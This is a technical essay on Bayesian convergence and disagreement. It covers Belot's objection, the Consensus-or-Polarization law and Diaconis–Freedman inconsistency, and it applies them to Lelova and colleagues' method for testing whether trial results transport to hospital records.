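1. Follow one of the listed sequences. Each matching digit halves the share of the probability that belongs to coin-tossing and leaves that sequence's share untouched. The fourth sequence on the list starts at only 0.00045, but it overtakes coin-tossing within 11 digits, and the investigator now favours a repeating pattern.
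2. Show digits that contradict the most probable listed sequence still in play. Each one cuts the total share of the listed sequences at least tenfold and the share of coin-tossing only by half, so the investigator soon favours no pattern.
3. Return to the first step with a listed sequence that fits all the digits so far. There always is one, because any finite string can be the start of a repeating sequence.

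Belot proves that sequences like this are typical in a topological sense, which can be explained with a game. Two players take turns adding a block of digits of any finite length to a sequence. A property is typical if the second player can force the finished sequence to have it, however the first one plays. Here the second player can force endless wavering by carrying out the first two steps on every turn. The open-minded investigator therefore fails on typical sequences, yet gives failure a probability of zero.

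Belot points out that any method of answering the question that stays open to both answers will also fail on typical sequences, so the complaint is about the Bayesian's certainty of success. A sensible person might adopt a prior as the best available and still think it could fail, but Bayesianism does not allow that doubt. Banning open-minded priors would not help much, because the same problem arises in forecasting. A Bayesian who gives daily probabilities of snow must be certain that the forecasts will match the observed frequencies in the long run, yet Belot shows that they fail to match on typical sequences of weather.

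Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that the argument depends on countable additivity, the addition rule for infinitely many events, which the Blackwell–Dubins theorem also assumes. A Bayesian who rejects this rule may doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth.

This can happen with a drug whose effect wears off. Suppose a drug against an infection either never works, leaving the recovery rate at 0.5, or raises the rate to 0.6 at first. In the second case, the germs become resistant after N patients and the rate returns to 0.5. Without countable additivity, an investigator can give every value of N a probability of zero and still be certain that N is finite. The probability that resistance has arisen by the thousandth patient, or the millionth, is then zero. At every stage, the investigator has to assess the second hypothesis as if it predicted a rate of 0.6 for every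 patient so far. If the drug did work at first, the later patients will eventually outweigh the earlier ones, and the investigator will become certain that it never worked. An investigator who starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half can foresee this, and so gives a probability of one half to ending up certain of a falsehood.

*Deceptive Credences* (2020) examines cases of this kind, in which people cannot tell whether they are becoming certain of a truth or of a falsehood. These cases show that Elga's reply makes humility permissible by giving up the guarantee of convergence, which was the Bayesian's answer to the charge of subjectivity. The objection still applies to everyone who keeps countable additivity, including those who rely on the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. According to *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), Bayesians who use imprecise probabilities can also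 escape the objection.

Another reply is to keep countable additivity and question whether topological typicality matters. On every turn of the same game, the second player could add enough 1s to push their running frequency above 0.99, then enough 0s to push it below 0.01. Typical sequences therefore have no long-run frequency. Anyone who expects a drug to have a stable recovery rate has already, with good reason, given typical sequences a probability of zero. This reply is persuasive for repeated experiments, but less so for a question such as whether a planet's motion is periodic, where no one has assumed that the observations are independent draws.

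### Consensus or polarisation

Nielsen and Stewart ask what happens when absolute continuity, the condition of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, holds only in part. Any probability distribution P divides into two parts relative to another distribution Q. One part, with weight δ, is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. The other, with weight 1 − δ, lies entirely on an event to which Q gives probability zero. If one person has P and another has Q, their disagreement is again the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. Under Nielsen and Stewart's Consensus-or-Polarization Law, the person with P must give probability δ to this disagreement shrinking to zero and probability 1 − δ to its growing to 1, the largest possible value. That person therefore gives no probability to its settling at 0.6, say, or oscillating for ever.

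The law has three conditions besides countable additivity:

- The evidence is shared, so Q gives positive probability to any finite body of evidence that P does.
- It is increasing, so nobody forgets anything.
- It is complete, so an infinite record would settle every question on which the two people have opinions.

Ben and Carla, from the coin example, meet all three. Carla gives half of her probability to exact fairness and half to Ben's uniform prior, so for her δ is one half. She expects to reach consensus with Ben if the coin is biased. If it is fair, she expects complete polarisation, because she will become certain that it is fair while Ben's probability of fairness stays at zero. Carla's prior contains all of Ben's, so for him δ is 1 and he is certain of consensus, even though Carla gives permanent disagreement a probability of one half.

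Nielsen and Stewart conclude that the classical guarantee of agreement comes more from absolute continuity than from Bayesian learning, and that rationality does not require absolute continuity. Earman had considered whether shared judgements about what has zero probability help define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this idea comes close to assuming the agreement that the theorem was supposed to explain.

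A defender can reply that people who polarise completely may still disagree about very little, since Ben's and Carla's forecasts for the next toss converge even if the coin is fair. Titelbaum also doubts that science needs a way to resolve every rational dispute, since good scientists disagree about how to draw conclusions as well as about the conclusions. Subjective Bayesians can attribute existing agreement to shared biology and culture. This position is reasonable, but anyone who takes it gives up the claim that evidence produces agreement whatever priors people start with.

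### Priors drawn at random

Miller and Sanchirico (1997), in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, show that two priors picked at random almost never meet the condition. They consider two randomly chosen people who both see an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. They prove that, with probability 1, the two will never come to agree even about the next digit, and each will be certain of some event that the other considers impossible.

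The proof treats a prior as a list of forecasts, one for every possible history. In the simplest case, which Freedman worked out in 1966, each forecast is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Two people's forecasts then differ by a third on average, and they still do after a thousand digits, because the forecasts for that history are independent of the earlier ones. Miller and Sanchirico extend the result to many other ways of drawing priors. In one of their examples, each person is certain that the chance of a 1 is some fixed number. These numbers are spread evenly over the population, so the probability that two people picked at random hold the same number is zero.

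Neither population resembles a group of researchers. People in the first learn nothing from experience. After a thousand recoveries in a row, their forecast for the next patient is as arbitrary as their first. Everyone in the second is a dogmatist. The forecasts of the sceptics and optimists with k imaginary patients each, by contrast, all approach the observed frequency, so any two of them would converge. The theorem's conditions therefore exclude that population.

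So the result is a poor model of real disagreement, but it shows where agreement comes from. Bayes' rule alone doesn't determine what a past patient reveals about the next one, and people converge because their priors already treat the patients as alike. Miller and Sanchirico draw a similar lesson and want theorists to openly adopt substantive restrictions on beliefs, based on evidence about how people learn.

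### Infinitely many unknowns

Freedman's 1963 theorem covers observations with finitely many possible outcomes. The same paper showed that the guarantee fails when an observation can be any positive whole number. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes one of its examples, in which the true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4 and the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it. Yet the posterior concentrates on a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. Bayesians tended to answer that nobody would use such a prior, so Diaconis and Freedman examined one that a statistician had proposed for practical work.

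The task is to estimate a quantity θ, such as the effect of a treatment, from measurements that each equal θ plus an error. The errors are symmetric around zero, but the shape of their distribution is unknown. The investigator gives θ a standard normal prior. For the unknown shape, the investigator uses a Dirichlet prior, which is a distribution over whole distributions centred on a chosen base curve. Here the base is the Cauchy curve, a bell shape with heavy tails. The estimate then goes wrong as follows:

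1. When no two measurements coincide, the Dirichlet prior learns very little about the shape of the errors. For some true shapes, the estimate ends up almost the same as if the investigator had assumed Cauchy errors from the start.
2. Under that assumption, the posterior concentrates on the value of θ for which the average of ln[1 + (X − θ)²] over the measurements X is smallest.
3. Suppose that θ is really 0 and that the errors are +2 or −2, equally often. At θ = 0 the average is ln 5. At θ = √3, about 1.73, and at θ = −√3 it is ln 4, which is the minimum.
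4. Each measurement therefore multiplies the odds in favour of one of these wrong values over the truth by 5/4 on average. After 100 measurements the factor is about five billion.
5. Whichever sign is more common among the errors so far determines which wrong value leads. That changes infinitely often, so the estimate swings between 1.73 and −1.73 for ever.

The actual proof replaces the two-point errors with a smooth distribution that has its highest peak at zero and a lower peak on each side. Simply averaging the measurements would easily recover θ.

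One remedy is to use a different base curve. With a normal curve, the second step minimises the average squared distance from the measurements, and for symmetric errors the minimum tends to the true θ. Diaconis and Freedman report that the estimate is consistent for every symmetric error distribution they consider if the base curve has a suitable convexity property, as the normal curve does. For whole-number data, Freedman proposed "tail-free" priors, which give each outcome in turn a share of the remaining probability. These priors are consistent everywhere and can approximate any other prior. Diaconis and Freedman also recommend inventing data sets, computing each posterior and revising the prior if the answers look absurd.

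Lorraine Schwartz proved a more general consistency result in 1965. The posterior concentrates around the true distribution if the prior gives positive probability to every Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood of it, however small. This condition is stricter than giving positive probability to every ordinary neighbourhood. The Dirichlet prior does not meet it when the errors have a smooth distribution, because the prior produces only discrete distributions, whose divergence from a smooth one is infinite.

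Diaconis and Freedman expected similar trouble in large finite samples when there are many parameters, though they did not prove it. In smooth problems with few parameters, they agreed that the data will overwhelm the details of the prior.

### Objections that reach a finite list of causal graphs

A fixed set of variables has a finite number of causal graphs: 3 for two variables, 25 for three and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. If every graph has a positive hypothesis prior, then every non-empty set of graphs has positive probability, so a guarantee that the investigator will "almost surely" succeed covers every graph. Belot's topological objection does not apply either, because no non-empty part of a finite list is topologically negligible. Random drawing gives the opposite of Miller and Sanchirico's result, because two hypothesis priors drawn from a smooth distribution over all the ways of dividing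 probability among the graphs will both give every graph a positive probability.

Some of the objections still apply because each graph also has parameters. The Diaconis–Freedman problem does not arise for graphs with finitely many parameters, such as those with linear relations and normal noise, or those whose variables take only a few values. It may arise for a graph that does not specify the shape of its noise distribution. Complete polarisation also remains possible if one investigator excludes the graph without an arrow.

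Earman's complaint that convergence theorems give no date for convergence applies here too. With ten variables, a uniform prior over directed acyclic graphs sets odds of about 4 × 10¹⁸ to 1 against the true graph, but a natural log Bayes factor of only about 43 is enough to overcome them. Small effects are again the greater difficulty, because an arrow can be arbitrarily weak, so no sample size is large enough to detect every arrow.

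The remaining difficulty arises even when there are only a few hypotheses. Belot gives the example of someone who sees only the results of a coin's tosses and has to say whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Observational data can likewise fail to determine the direction of a causal arrow, so two people whose probabilities for X→Y start 0.6 apart can observe X and Y forever and stay 0.6 apart. The Consensus-or-Polarization Law does not cover them, because their evidence is not complete.

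## The case that a neutral starting probability is harmless once there are trial data

*Learning Adjustment Sets from Observational and Limited Experimental Data* (Triantafillou and Cooper, 2021) began a series of methods that combine a small randomised trial with a large collection of hospital records. The hypotheses are claims about the records, such as "adjusting for age removes all the confounding", and the trial data are used to choose between them. Triantafillou and Cooper give the hypotheses equal prior probabilities, and they argue that this choice hardly matters because the prior's influence is already small in a small trial and shrinks as the trial grows.

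### Records and a trial from one population

Hospital records are plentiful but often confounded, and trials are often too small to give precise estimates. Triantafillou and Cooper's method looks for an adjustment set, meaning a set of recorded covariates that lets an investigator calculate the treatment's effect from the records. It uses each candidate set to predict what a trial would find, then scores the set by how well the prediction fits a real trial.

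Cheryl's migraines show how the scoring works. If adjusting for potassium deficiency is correct, a very long diary implies a migraine rate of 26% on days when someone makes her eat a banana. If no adjustment is needed, it implies a rate of 65%. Suppose a coin toss assigns her a banana on 50 days, and she has a migraine on 13 of them. The Bayes factor for adjusting over not adjusting is then about seven million.

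Another possibility is that no set of recorded covariates is enough. The diary then can't be used to predict the trial results, so the method uses a uniform parameter prior for the migraine rate. The Bayes factor for adjusting over this hypothesis is only about 6.5, so a trial confirms a valid set slowly, even though it can eliminate a badly wrong one almost at once.

Triantafillou and Cooper considered two hypothesis priors. For the first, they listed the causal graphs that fit the records and counted how many made each set of covariates valid. For the second, simpler prior, they treated all subsets of the covariates associated with both treatment and outcome as equally probable. The choice did not affect the method's behavior in random networks with five observed and five hidden variables. They had expected this, because the prior's impact "shrinks with increasing experimental samples",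 and they kept the simpler prior.

They also applied the method to statins and muscle pain, a recognised side effect. The records covered 100,000 patients in Pittsburgh, and the trial had 203 treated patients and 214 controls. The method selected only age from a list of age, sex, diabetes, thyroid disorders and high blood lipids. When they removed age from the list, it found no adjustment set. Both answers are plausible, but nobody knows the true graph, so the example can't show they are correct.

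In *Causal Markov Boundaries*, Triantafillou, Jabbari and Cooper (2021) used the same approach to predict outcomes for individual patients, again with a uniform hypothesis prior. They simulated 10,000 records and trials of 100, 200 or 1,000 patients. With ten observed variables, the combined data gave the most accurate predictions. But in the random graphs, the records alone did better than the trial alone, and often nearly as well as both together, because the bias in such graphs is often negligible. Success on random graphs is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle serious confounding. In a more informative simulation with a deliberately misleading covariate, predictions from the records alone got worse as the bias increased, while the combined method detected when the records were unreliable.

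Two later papers widened the range of usable data. *Learning Treatment Effects from Observational and Experimental Data* (Triantafillou, Jabbari and Cooper, 2023) allowed for trials that measured fewer covariates than the hospital did. *Learning Causal Markov Boundaries with Mixed Observational and Experimental Data* (Lelova et al., 2024) extended the earlier method from discrete data to mixed data.

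### Carrying a trial's result to other patients

Patients in a trial (the source population) often differ from the patients whom a doctor wants to treat (the target population). Pearl and Bareinboim call a causal quantity in the target transportable if experiments and observations in the source, together with observations in the target, determine its value. Like identifiability, transportability depends on assumptions, but these also cover how the two populations may differ. Any effect that is identifiable from observations in the target alone is transportable, since it needs no experiment.

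*Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011) introduced selection diagrams to express these assumptions. A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra nodes, usually drawn as squares, each with an arrow to a variable whose distribution, or whose dependence on its causes, may differ between the populations. A variable without such an arrow depends on its causes in the same way in both populations.

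Someone who knows the selection diagram can read off which covariates allow a result to be carried over. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2025), in *Testing Identifiability and Transportability with Observational and Experimental Data*, dealt with the more common case in which nobody knows it. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability Without Graphs*, published a revised version. They look for a set Z of covariates, all measured before treatment, that satisfies two conditions:

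- Z is a backdoor set in the target, so P(Y | do(X), Z, target) = P(Y | X, Z, target). Among patients with the same values of Z, the records show the true effect of treatment.
- Z is s-admissible, so P(Y | do(X), Z, source) = P(Y | do(X), Z, target). Among patients with the same values of Z, treatment leads to the same outcomes in both populations.

A set that meets both conditions is an s-admissible backdoor set, or a valid set for short. Lelova and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with four graphs, each with a treatment X, an outcome Y and two covariates, Z and W. The medical examples in this table are hypothetical cases that would produce the same patterns, with a drug trial as the source and a clinic as the target.

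| Graph | Medical example | Status of {Z, W} | Valid sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Age (Z) and kidney function (W) affect both prescribing and recovery, and their distributions differ between trial and clinic | Backdoor and s-admissible | {Z, W} |
| (b) | As in (a), but the clinic's doctors also take account of frailty, which affects recovery and which nobody records | S-admissible only | None |
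| (c) | Age (Z) affects prescribing and recovery. W is a blood test that reflects unrecorded severity, and the two laboratories calibrate it differently | Backdoor only | {Z} |
| (d) | Z is whether the patient saw a specialist, and W is a trait that affects only recovery | Neither | {W} and the empty set |

In graph (b), the trial alone would give the right answer for the clinic if frailty is equally common in both places among patients of the same age and kidney function. An investigator who does not know the graph cannot tell this, so the method gives no estimate. In graph (c), the same blood test result indicates different degrees of severity in the two places, so comparing patients with equal results introduces an error.

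Graph (d) is the least obvious. Suppose anxious patients tend to see a specialist and also tend to ask for the drug, while severely ill patients tend to see a specialist and recover less often. Anxiety and severity are unrelated in the clinic as a whole. Among patients who saw a specialist, however, the calm ones are more likely to be severely ill, because anxiety doesn't explain their visit. Adjusting for specialist visits (Z) therefore creates an association between treatment and recovery that the drug doesn't cause. If referral habits also differ between the trial and the clinic, the same adjustment makes the two populations less comparable. Leaving Z out solves both problems. Many methods adjust for every available covariate, and they will give a biased answer here.

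The two populations may even have different causal arrows. If doctors in the source population use W when they prescribe but the clinic's doctors ignore it, adjusting for Z alone may be enough in the clinic but not in the source population. Lelova and colleagues point out that a set can be valid for carrying a trial's result from one population to the other but not in the reverse direction.

### From an equality to a Bayes factor

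If Z is valid, the two conditions together imply that

P(Y | do(X), Z, source) = P(Y | X, Z, target).

The trial provides an estimate of the left side, and the clinic's records provide an estimate of the right side. The method asks whether the two agree. Let θ stand for the outcome rates in every cell, where a cell is one combination of treatment and covariate values. The two marginal likelihoods are

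P(trial | records, valid) = ∫ P(trial | θ) f(θ | records) dθ

P(trial | records, not valid) = ∫ P(trial | θ) f(θ) dθ

If the set is valid, the method uses what the investigator has learned from the records as the parameter prior for the trial. Otherwise, it ignores the records and uses a vague parameter prior.

For discrete data with a Dirichlet prior, both integrals have exact solutions. Take a single cell with two possible outcomes and a uniform prior. Let the records contain S recoveries and F failures, and the trial s recoveries and f failures. With B for the beta function, the solutions are

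P(trial | records, valid) = B(1 + S + s, 1 + F + f) / B(1 + S, 1 + F)

P(trial | records, not valid) = B(1 + s, 1 + f)

With several cells, each marginal likelihood is the product of the results for the separate cells.

Forecasting the trial one patient at a time gives the same numbers. Suppose that half of 5,000 patients in the records recovered. Someone who believes that the set is valid forecasts a recovery rate of one half for the first trial patient and hardly changes that forecast afterwards. Someone who believes that the set is not valid also starts at one half, but moves to two thirds if the first patient recovers and to one third if not. If the trial's true rate is also one half, this second person's early forecasts tend to be less accurate, which shifts the Bayes factor towards validity. Each further patient soon adds very little to that shift, because the second person's forecasts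 settle near one half.

For continuous covariates, Lelova and colleagues use logistic regression, which has no exact solution. They draw many sets of coefficients from the posterior given the records, and many others from a vague prior. They then average the probability of the trial data over each group of draws to approximate the marginal likelihoods.

They set the hypothesis prior for validity to 0.5 because records from the clinic alone, which contain nothing about the trial's population, can't show whether a set is s-admissible. They expect the prior to matter little, because it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds while the evidence grows.

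A probability of 0.5 for each set is not entirely neutral, because it makes the probability that at least one set is valid greater than 0.5 unless all the sets must be valid or invalid together. Graphs (a), (c) and (d) show that they need not be. An investigator who thinks that unrecorded confounding is common, as in graph (b), would start with a lower probability.

### The search and its guarantee

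Ten covariates have 1,024 subsets, and each extra covariate doubles the number. The method therefore searches step by step:

1. Start with the empty set and calculate the probability of the trial data on the assumption that it is valid.
2. Try adding each covariate that is not in the set and removing each one that is.
3. Make the single change that raises the score most, and repeat until no change raises it.
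4. Return an estimate based on both data sets if the final set's posterior probability of being valid exceeds 0.5. Otherwise return no estimate.

The search can miss a valid set if no single step towards it improves the score. Between two valid sets, it tends to choose the smaller one if the extra covariates give no information about the outcome. In the large-sample formula, adding one irrelevant binary covariate to the empty set only halves the score, however much data there are. This weak preference does little harm, since either set gives an unbiased estimate.

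The main theorem is that, if the records and the trial grow at the same rate, the posterior probability that a given set is valid tends to 1 when the set is valid and to 0 otherwise. The theorem assumes discrete data, faithfulness, a positive probability for every combination of values, and no cancellation of a certain kind.

Evidence accumulates much faster against an invalid set than for a valid one. Suppose a single cell contains N records and N trial patients, and half of each group recover. The Bayes factor for validity is then about √(N/π), which is 18 for N = 1,000. If the recovery rates are instead 0.5 in the records and 0.6 in the trial, the evidence against validity grows exponentially with N, and the odds against validity are about 1,400 to 1 at N = 1,000. With q cells and a binary outcome, the Bayes factor for a valid set grows in proportion to N^(q/2), so confirmation is considerably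 faster with more cells.

### Starting from 0.1 and from 0.9

Lelova and colleagues tested how the hypothesis prior affects the posterior. They used graph (a), in which {Z, W} is valid, with 100 random choices of parameters. Each simulation had 5,000 records and a trial of 50, 100 or 300 participants. They calculated the posterior probability that {Z, W} is valid under priors of 0.1 and 0.9, and plotted the difference.

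They describe the effect as negligible even for very small trials and as decreasing rapidly as trials grow. This is a strong result because the two priors start 0.8 apart. When the evidence favours validity, the posteriors come within 0.05 of each other only if the Bayes factor is above about 170. For data like these, starting at 0.5 is well supported. Triantafillou and Cooper's comparison of two priors over adjustment sets supports the same conclusion.

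The test covers only a valid set, in a model where the records determine several coefficients quite precisely. It does not show how much the prior matters when a set is slightly biased or when there are few quantities to compare.

The main simulations of the method's predictions used the same sample sizes. In graph (a), where all the estimates were unbiased, the method predicted outcomes in the target about as well as estimates from the records did, and better than estimates from the trial alone. In graph (d), it left out Z and did better than every estimate that adjusted for both covariates. However, the simulated difference between populations in graph (d) was extreme and therefore easy to detect. When both hidden causes were high, Z had a probability of 0.01 of being present in one population and 0.99 in the other.

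### A ceiling set by the records

The convergence theorem lets both samples grow together, whereas the claim that the trial will decide suggests a fixed set of records and a growing trial. Lelova and colleagues do not discuss what happens then, but the answer follows from their formula. As the trial grows, it reveals the true rates θ₀ ever more precisely, and the Bayes factor for validity tends to

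f(θ₀ | records) / f(θ₀),

the posterior density given the records divided by the parameter prior density, both at the true value. This is a finite number, so an unlimited trial supplies only a limited amount of evidence.

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem explains why. Someone who believes the set is valid and someone who doesn't both assign positive density to the same range of rates, so their forecasts for the trial merge and the Bayes factor between them converges to a finite value.

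Consider a single cell with a uniform parameter prior and 5,000 records, half of them recoveries. Suppose that exactly half of the trial patients recover too, which is as favourable to validity as the data could be. The closed form gives these values:

| Trial participants | Bayes factor for validity | Posterior from 0.1 | Posterior from 0.9 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
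| 100 | 8.0 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 300 | 13.5 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| 5,000 | 39.9 | 0.82 | 0.997 | 0.18 |
| Unlimited | 56.4 | 0.86 | 0.998 | 0.14 |

Here the hypothesis prior is not harmless, because the method returns an estimate only if the posterior exceeds 0.5. That requires a Bayes factor above 1 with a prior of 0.5, and above 9 with a prior of 0.1. With 100 participants, an investigator who starts at 0.5 gets an estimate and one who starts at 0.1 does not. Even an unlimited trial leaves them with different degrees of confidence, and only more records could narrow the difference.

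The ceiling rises steeply with the number of cells. If the same 5,000 records fall equally into four independent cells, each with a recovery rate of one half, the limit is the product of four densities of about 28, or roughly 630,000. Strong evidence also requires far fewer participants. With participants spread evenly over the cells and results exactly on target, the Bayes factor is about 73 for 48 participants, 254 for 96 and 2,160 for 304. The gap between the two investigators is 0.11, 0.03 and 0.004 at these sizes, and about 0.00001 at the limit.

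Most real comparisons have at least this many cells. Even a trial with one binary covariate has four, because the drug and control groups each divide in two. The logistic model in the test of priors has four coefficients (for the intercept, the treatment, Z and W), so its ceiling should also be far above 56. The derivation therefore supports Lelova and colleagues' result, but it also shows that the result depends on how many quantities the records predict and how precisely they do so.

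### Small biases that the method accepts

A finite ceiling also limits the method's ability to reject an invalid set. In the earlier example of a single cell with 5,000 records, the recorded recovery rate is exactly one half. If the true rate in the trial is 0.52, the Bayes factor for validity tends to about 1 as the trial grows, so even an unlimited trial provides no evidence either way. If the true rate is 0.505, the Bayes factor tends to about 44 in favour of validity, although the set is invalid. At 0.55, it tends to about one in 1.4 billion. The records can't distinguish rates that lie within a few multiples of their sampling error, which is about 0.007 here.

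With several cells, agreement in most of them can hide a larger disagreement in one. Suppose three of four cells match exactly, and the fourth has a rate of 0.50 in the records and 0.55 in the trial. A bias of five percentage points would matter to the patients in that cell. But with 1,250 records in each cell, the Bayes factor tends to about 1,200 in favour of validity as the trial grows, because the three matching cells contribute a factor of more than 20,000, which outweighs the evidence from the fourth. The Bayes factor would overwhelmingly favour bias if there were ten times as many records, but once the trial is large, a tenfold increase in trial patients would not change the conclusion.

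The problem comes from the choice of hypotheses. "Valid" requires every cell to match, while "not valid" treats the records as useless for all cells. A set that works for most patients but fails for a few fits neither description, and the method chooses whichever is closer. In this example, changing the hypothesis prior from 0.5 to 0.1 would make no practical difference, since odds of 1,200 to 1 overwhelm both. Investigators starting from either prior would reach the same false conclusion.

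An experiment by Lelova and colleagues shows a weakness of this kind. They used a randomised marketing trial in which some of about 64,000 customers received a promotional email, and measured how much each customer spent. They added an artificial bias of 60 dollars to the spending of certain emailed customers in the portion of the data that served as observational. No set of covariates is valid in the altered data, so the method should reject the full set.

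When the bias affected every emailed customer in one sales channel, the method rejected the full set reliably. It also did so when they spread biases of different sizes over twelve subgroups so that the average was near zero. When the bias affected only new customers in one channel, the results were much weaker. With 15,000 observational records, the method rejected the full set in the following numbers of runs:

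| Trial participants | Rejections out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 500 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 11 |
| 3,000 | 13 |
| 5,000 | 14 |

A rival test by De Bartolomeis and colleagues, which looks for the subgroups where trial and records disagree most, rejected the full set in 19 or 20 of 20 runs when its user allowed only a small discrepancy. In other simulations with small trials, however, it often failed to reject invalid sets, which the Bayesian method rarely did. When Lelova and colleagues used all the marketing data, with 51,200 observational records and 12,800 trial participants, both methods detected the bias in the small subgroup.

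Another simulation had ten variables, but the two covariates that differed between the populations were hidden, so again no valid set existed. The method detected this in only 2 of 20 runs with 300 trial participants, 9 of 20 with 1,000 and 5 of 20 with 2,000. The drop from 9 to 5 could easily be chance. In the other runs it returned an estimate when it should have returned none. Lelova and colleagues note that these estimates predicted outcomes about as well as the best alternative, perhaps because the hidden covariates had only a modest effect. This is some reassurance for a user who wants a good prediction, but much less help to one who wants to know whether the records are free of confounding.

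### Errors that cancel

The method tests whether the trial's source rate equals the recorded rate in the target. A valid set implies this equality, but the equality does not imply that the set is valid. Three quantities are involved for each group of patients with the same covariates:

- a, the recovery rate under treatment in the source, which the trial estimates;
- b, the recovery rate that the same treatment would produce in the target;
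- c, the recovery rate among patients in the target who happened to receive the treatment, which the records estimate.

A set is s-admissible if a = b and a backdoor set if b = c. If only one of these equalities fails, a and c must differ, and enough data of both kinds will reveal the difference. If both fail, a and c can still be equal, because the difference between the populations can exactly cancel the confounding. Lelova and colleagues assume that this does not happen for every treatment, outcome and covariate value at once. They need this extra assumption because ordinary faithfulness does not rule it out.

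Suppose 50% of a clinic's patients would recover if all of them took a drug. The trial recruited fitter people, and 60% of them recovered. The clinic's doctors also prefer to give the drug to their fitter patients, and 60% of those recovered. If nobody recorded fitness, the trial and the clinic's records show the same recovery rate. The method's probability that its set is valid then goes to 1, and it predicts a recovery rate of 60% for the clinic's patients in general, which is ten percentage points too high.

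More source trial data only make the estimate of a more precise, and more records do the same for c. Neither kind of data measures b, the rate that matters. Because this is an identifiability problem, even infinite samples of both would not reveal the mistake.

A cautious investigator could add "the two errors cancel" as a third hypothesis. If it has the same parameter prior for the common rate as "valid", then it and "valid" assign the same probability to every possible result. Their Bayes factor is therefore 1, and their posterior odds always equal their prior odds. Assuming that errors do not cancel means giving this hypothesis a prior probability of zero.

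The usual defence, that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, is convincing if the two errors have unrelated causes. In the clinic example they have a common cause, since trial recruiters and prescribing doctors both favour fitter patients, so we should expect errors in the same direction. The errors also need not be exactly equal to cause trouble. With 5,000 records in a single cell, a difference of less than about two percentage points between a and c still counts in favour of validity.

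Researchers who work on prediction face a related obstacle when they have no outcome data from the target population. They must assume that patients with the same covariates have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations, an assumption that *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) describes as untestable from the observed data and sometimes controversial. The records used by Lelova and colleagues include outcomes from the target, which is why their method can detect many failures. But nobody randomised those patients' treatment, so someone would have to randomise treatment in the target population to check the trial's result against b itself.

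## Views on what the prior should do when observation cannot tell cause from effect

Even when X→Y and Y→X can produce the same distributions of data, each direction has its own parameter prior, and the two priors may give those distributions different weights. The data then shift the odds between the directions, but the odds level off as more data are collected.

Lungu and colleagues calculate the limit of the posterior probability for two variables with a linear relation and normal noise. If X causes Y, the posterior probability of X→Y tends, as the sample grows, to a constant that depends on the priors. This constant is neither 0 nor 1 as long as both parameter priors have positive density at the relevant values. Statisticians disagree about how to respond. Some choose priors under which the data favor neither direction, some treat the change from prior to posterior probability as evidence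 about the direction, and some report how much the result depends on the prior.

### How the priors fix the limit

X→Y has three unknown quantities: the effect w of X on Y, the variance v of X, and the variance u of the noise in Y. Y→X produces the same distribution of data if Y has variance s = w²v + u, the effect of Y on X is wv/s, and the noise in X has variance uv/s. Let θ stand for the three values under X→Y and γ(θ) for the matching values under Y→X. The limit then follows in four steps:

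1. In a large sample, the likelihood has a sharp peak at the best-fitting parameter values. The marginal likelihood is close to the height of the peak, times its volume, times the prior density there.
2. The peaks for the two directions are equally high, because each direction can match any distribution that the other produces. The heights cancel.
3. The volumes shrink at the same rate as the sample grows, since both directions have three parameters. Their ratio tends to the Jacobian of γ, the factor by which γ stretches or shrinks a small volume. Here it is v/s.
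4. The best-fitting values tend to the true values θ* under X→Y and to γ(θ*) under Y→X.

With equal hypothesis priors, the odds of X→Y against Y→X therefore tend to

π(θ* | X→Y) / [π(γ(θ*) | Y→X) × v/s],

where π is the parameter prior density.

In the earlier example, X has variance 1 and Y is X plus noise of variance 1. The matching values under Y→X are an effect of 0.5, a variance of 2 for Y and a noise variance of 0.5. Suppose each variance has an exponential prior with mean 1, and the effect has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variance priors favour X→Y by a factor of e^0.5, about 1.65. The effect prior favours Y→X, because its density is 0.242 at an effect of 1 and 0.352 at an effect of 0.5. The product of these two ratios, divided by the Jacobian of one half, gives limiting odds of about 2.27 for X→Y, which is a probability of 0.69.

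| Standard deviation of the prior on the effect | Limiting probability of X→Y |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| Very large | 0.77 |

A prior that expects small effects favours Y→X here, because the matching effect in that direction is only half as large. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.25, the investigator becomes almost certain that Y causes X, which is false, and more observations of the same kind do not correct the error.

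Observations reveal nothing about the direction beyond the joint distribution of X and Y. The 0.69 is the probability that the investigator would have given to X→Y if they had known that distribution before seeing any data. The limit would also be 0.69 if Y caused X with an effect of 0.5, since the data would look the same. In one of Lungu and colleagues' simulations, the limit favours the wrong direction. They point out that changing the threshold for accepting a direction would not help, because the right threshold depends on the unknown true parameters.

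The effect of unequal hypothesis priors also persists. In this example, someone who gave X→Y a probability of 0.9 and Y→X 0.1 would end with a probability of 0.95 for X→Y, and someone who started with the opposite probabilities would end with 0.20. The data do rule out the graph without an arrow, as the evidence against it grows by about 0.35 nats per observation. With more variables, the posterior concentrates on the true graph's Markov equivalence class, and the priors determine how it divides among the graphs in that class.

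### Equal scores for equivalent graphs

In *Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013, first presented in 1994), Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering distinguish belief networks from causal networks. The arrows of a belief network only summarise independences, so equivalent graphs count as one hypothesis and should receive the same score. Heckerman and colleagues call this score equivalence.

Some natural priors violate it. Suppose that X and Y are yes-or-no variables. Under X→Y, the investigator puts independent uniform priors on the probability of X, on the probability of Y given X, and on the probability of Y without X. Under Y→X, the investigator does the same with the variables swapped. An earlier score by Cooper and Herskovits used uniform priors of this kind. If n(X) is the number of cases with X, the integrals give a simple Bayes factor for X→Y over Y→X:

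[n(Y) + 1][n(not Y) + 1] / {[n(X) + 1][n(not X) + 1]}

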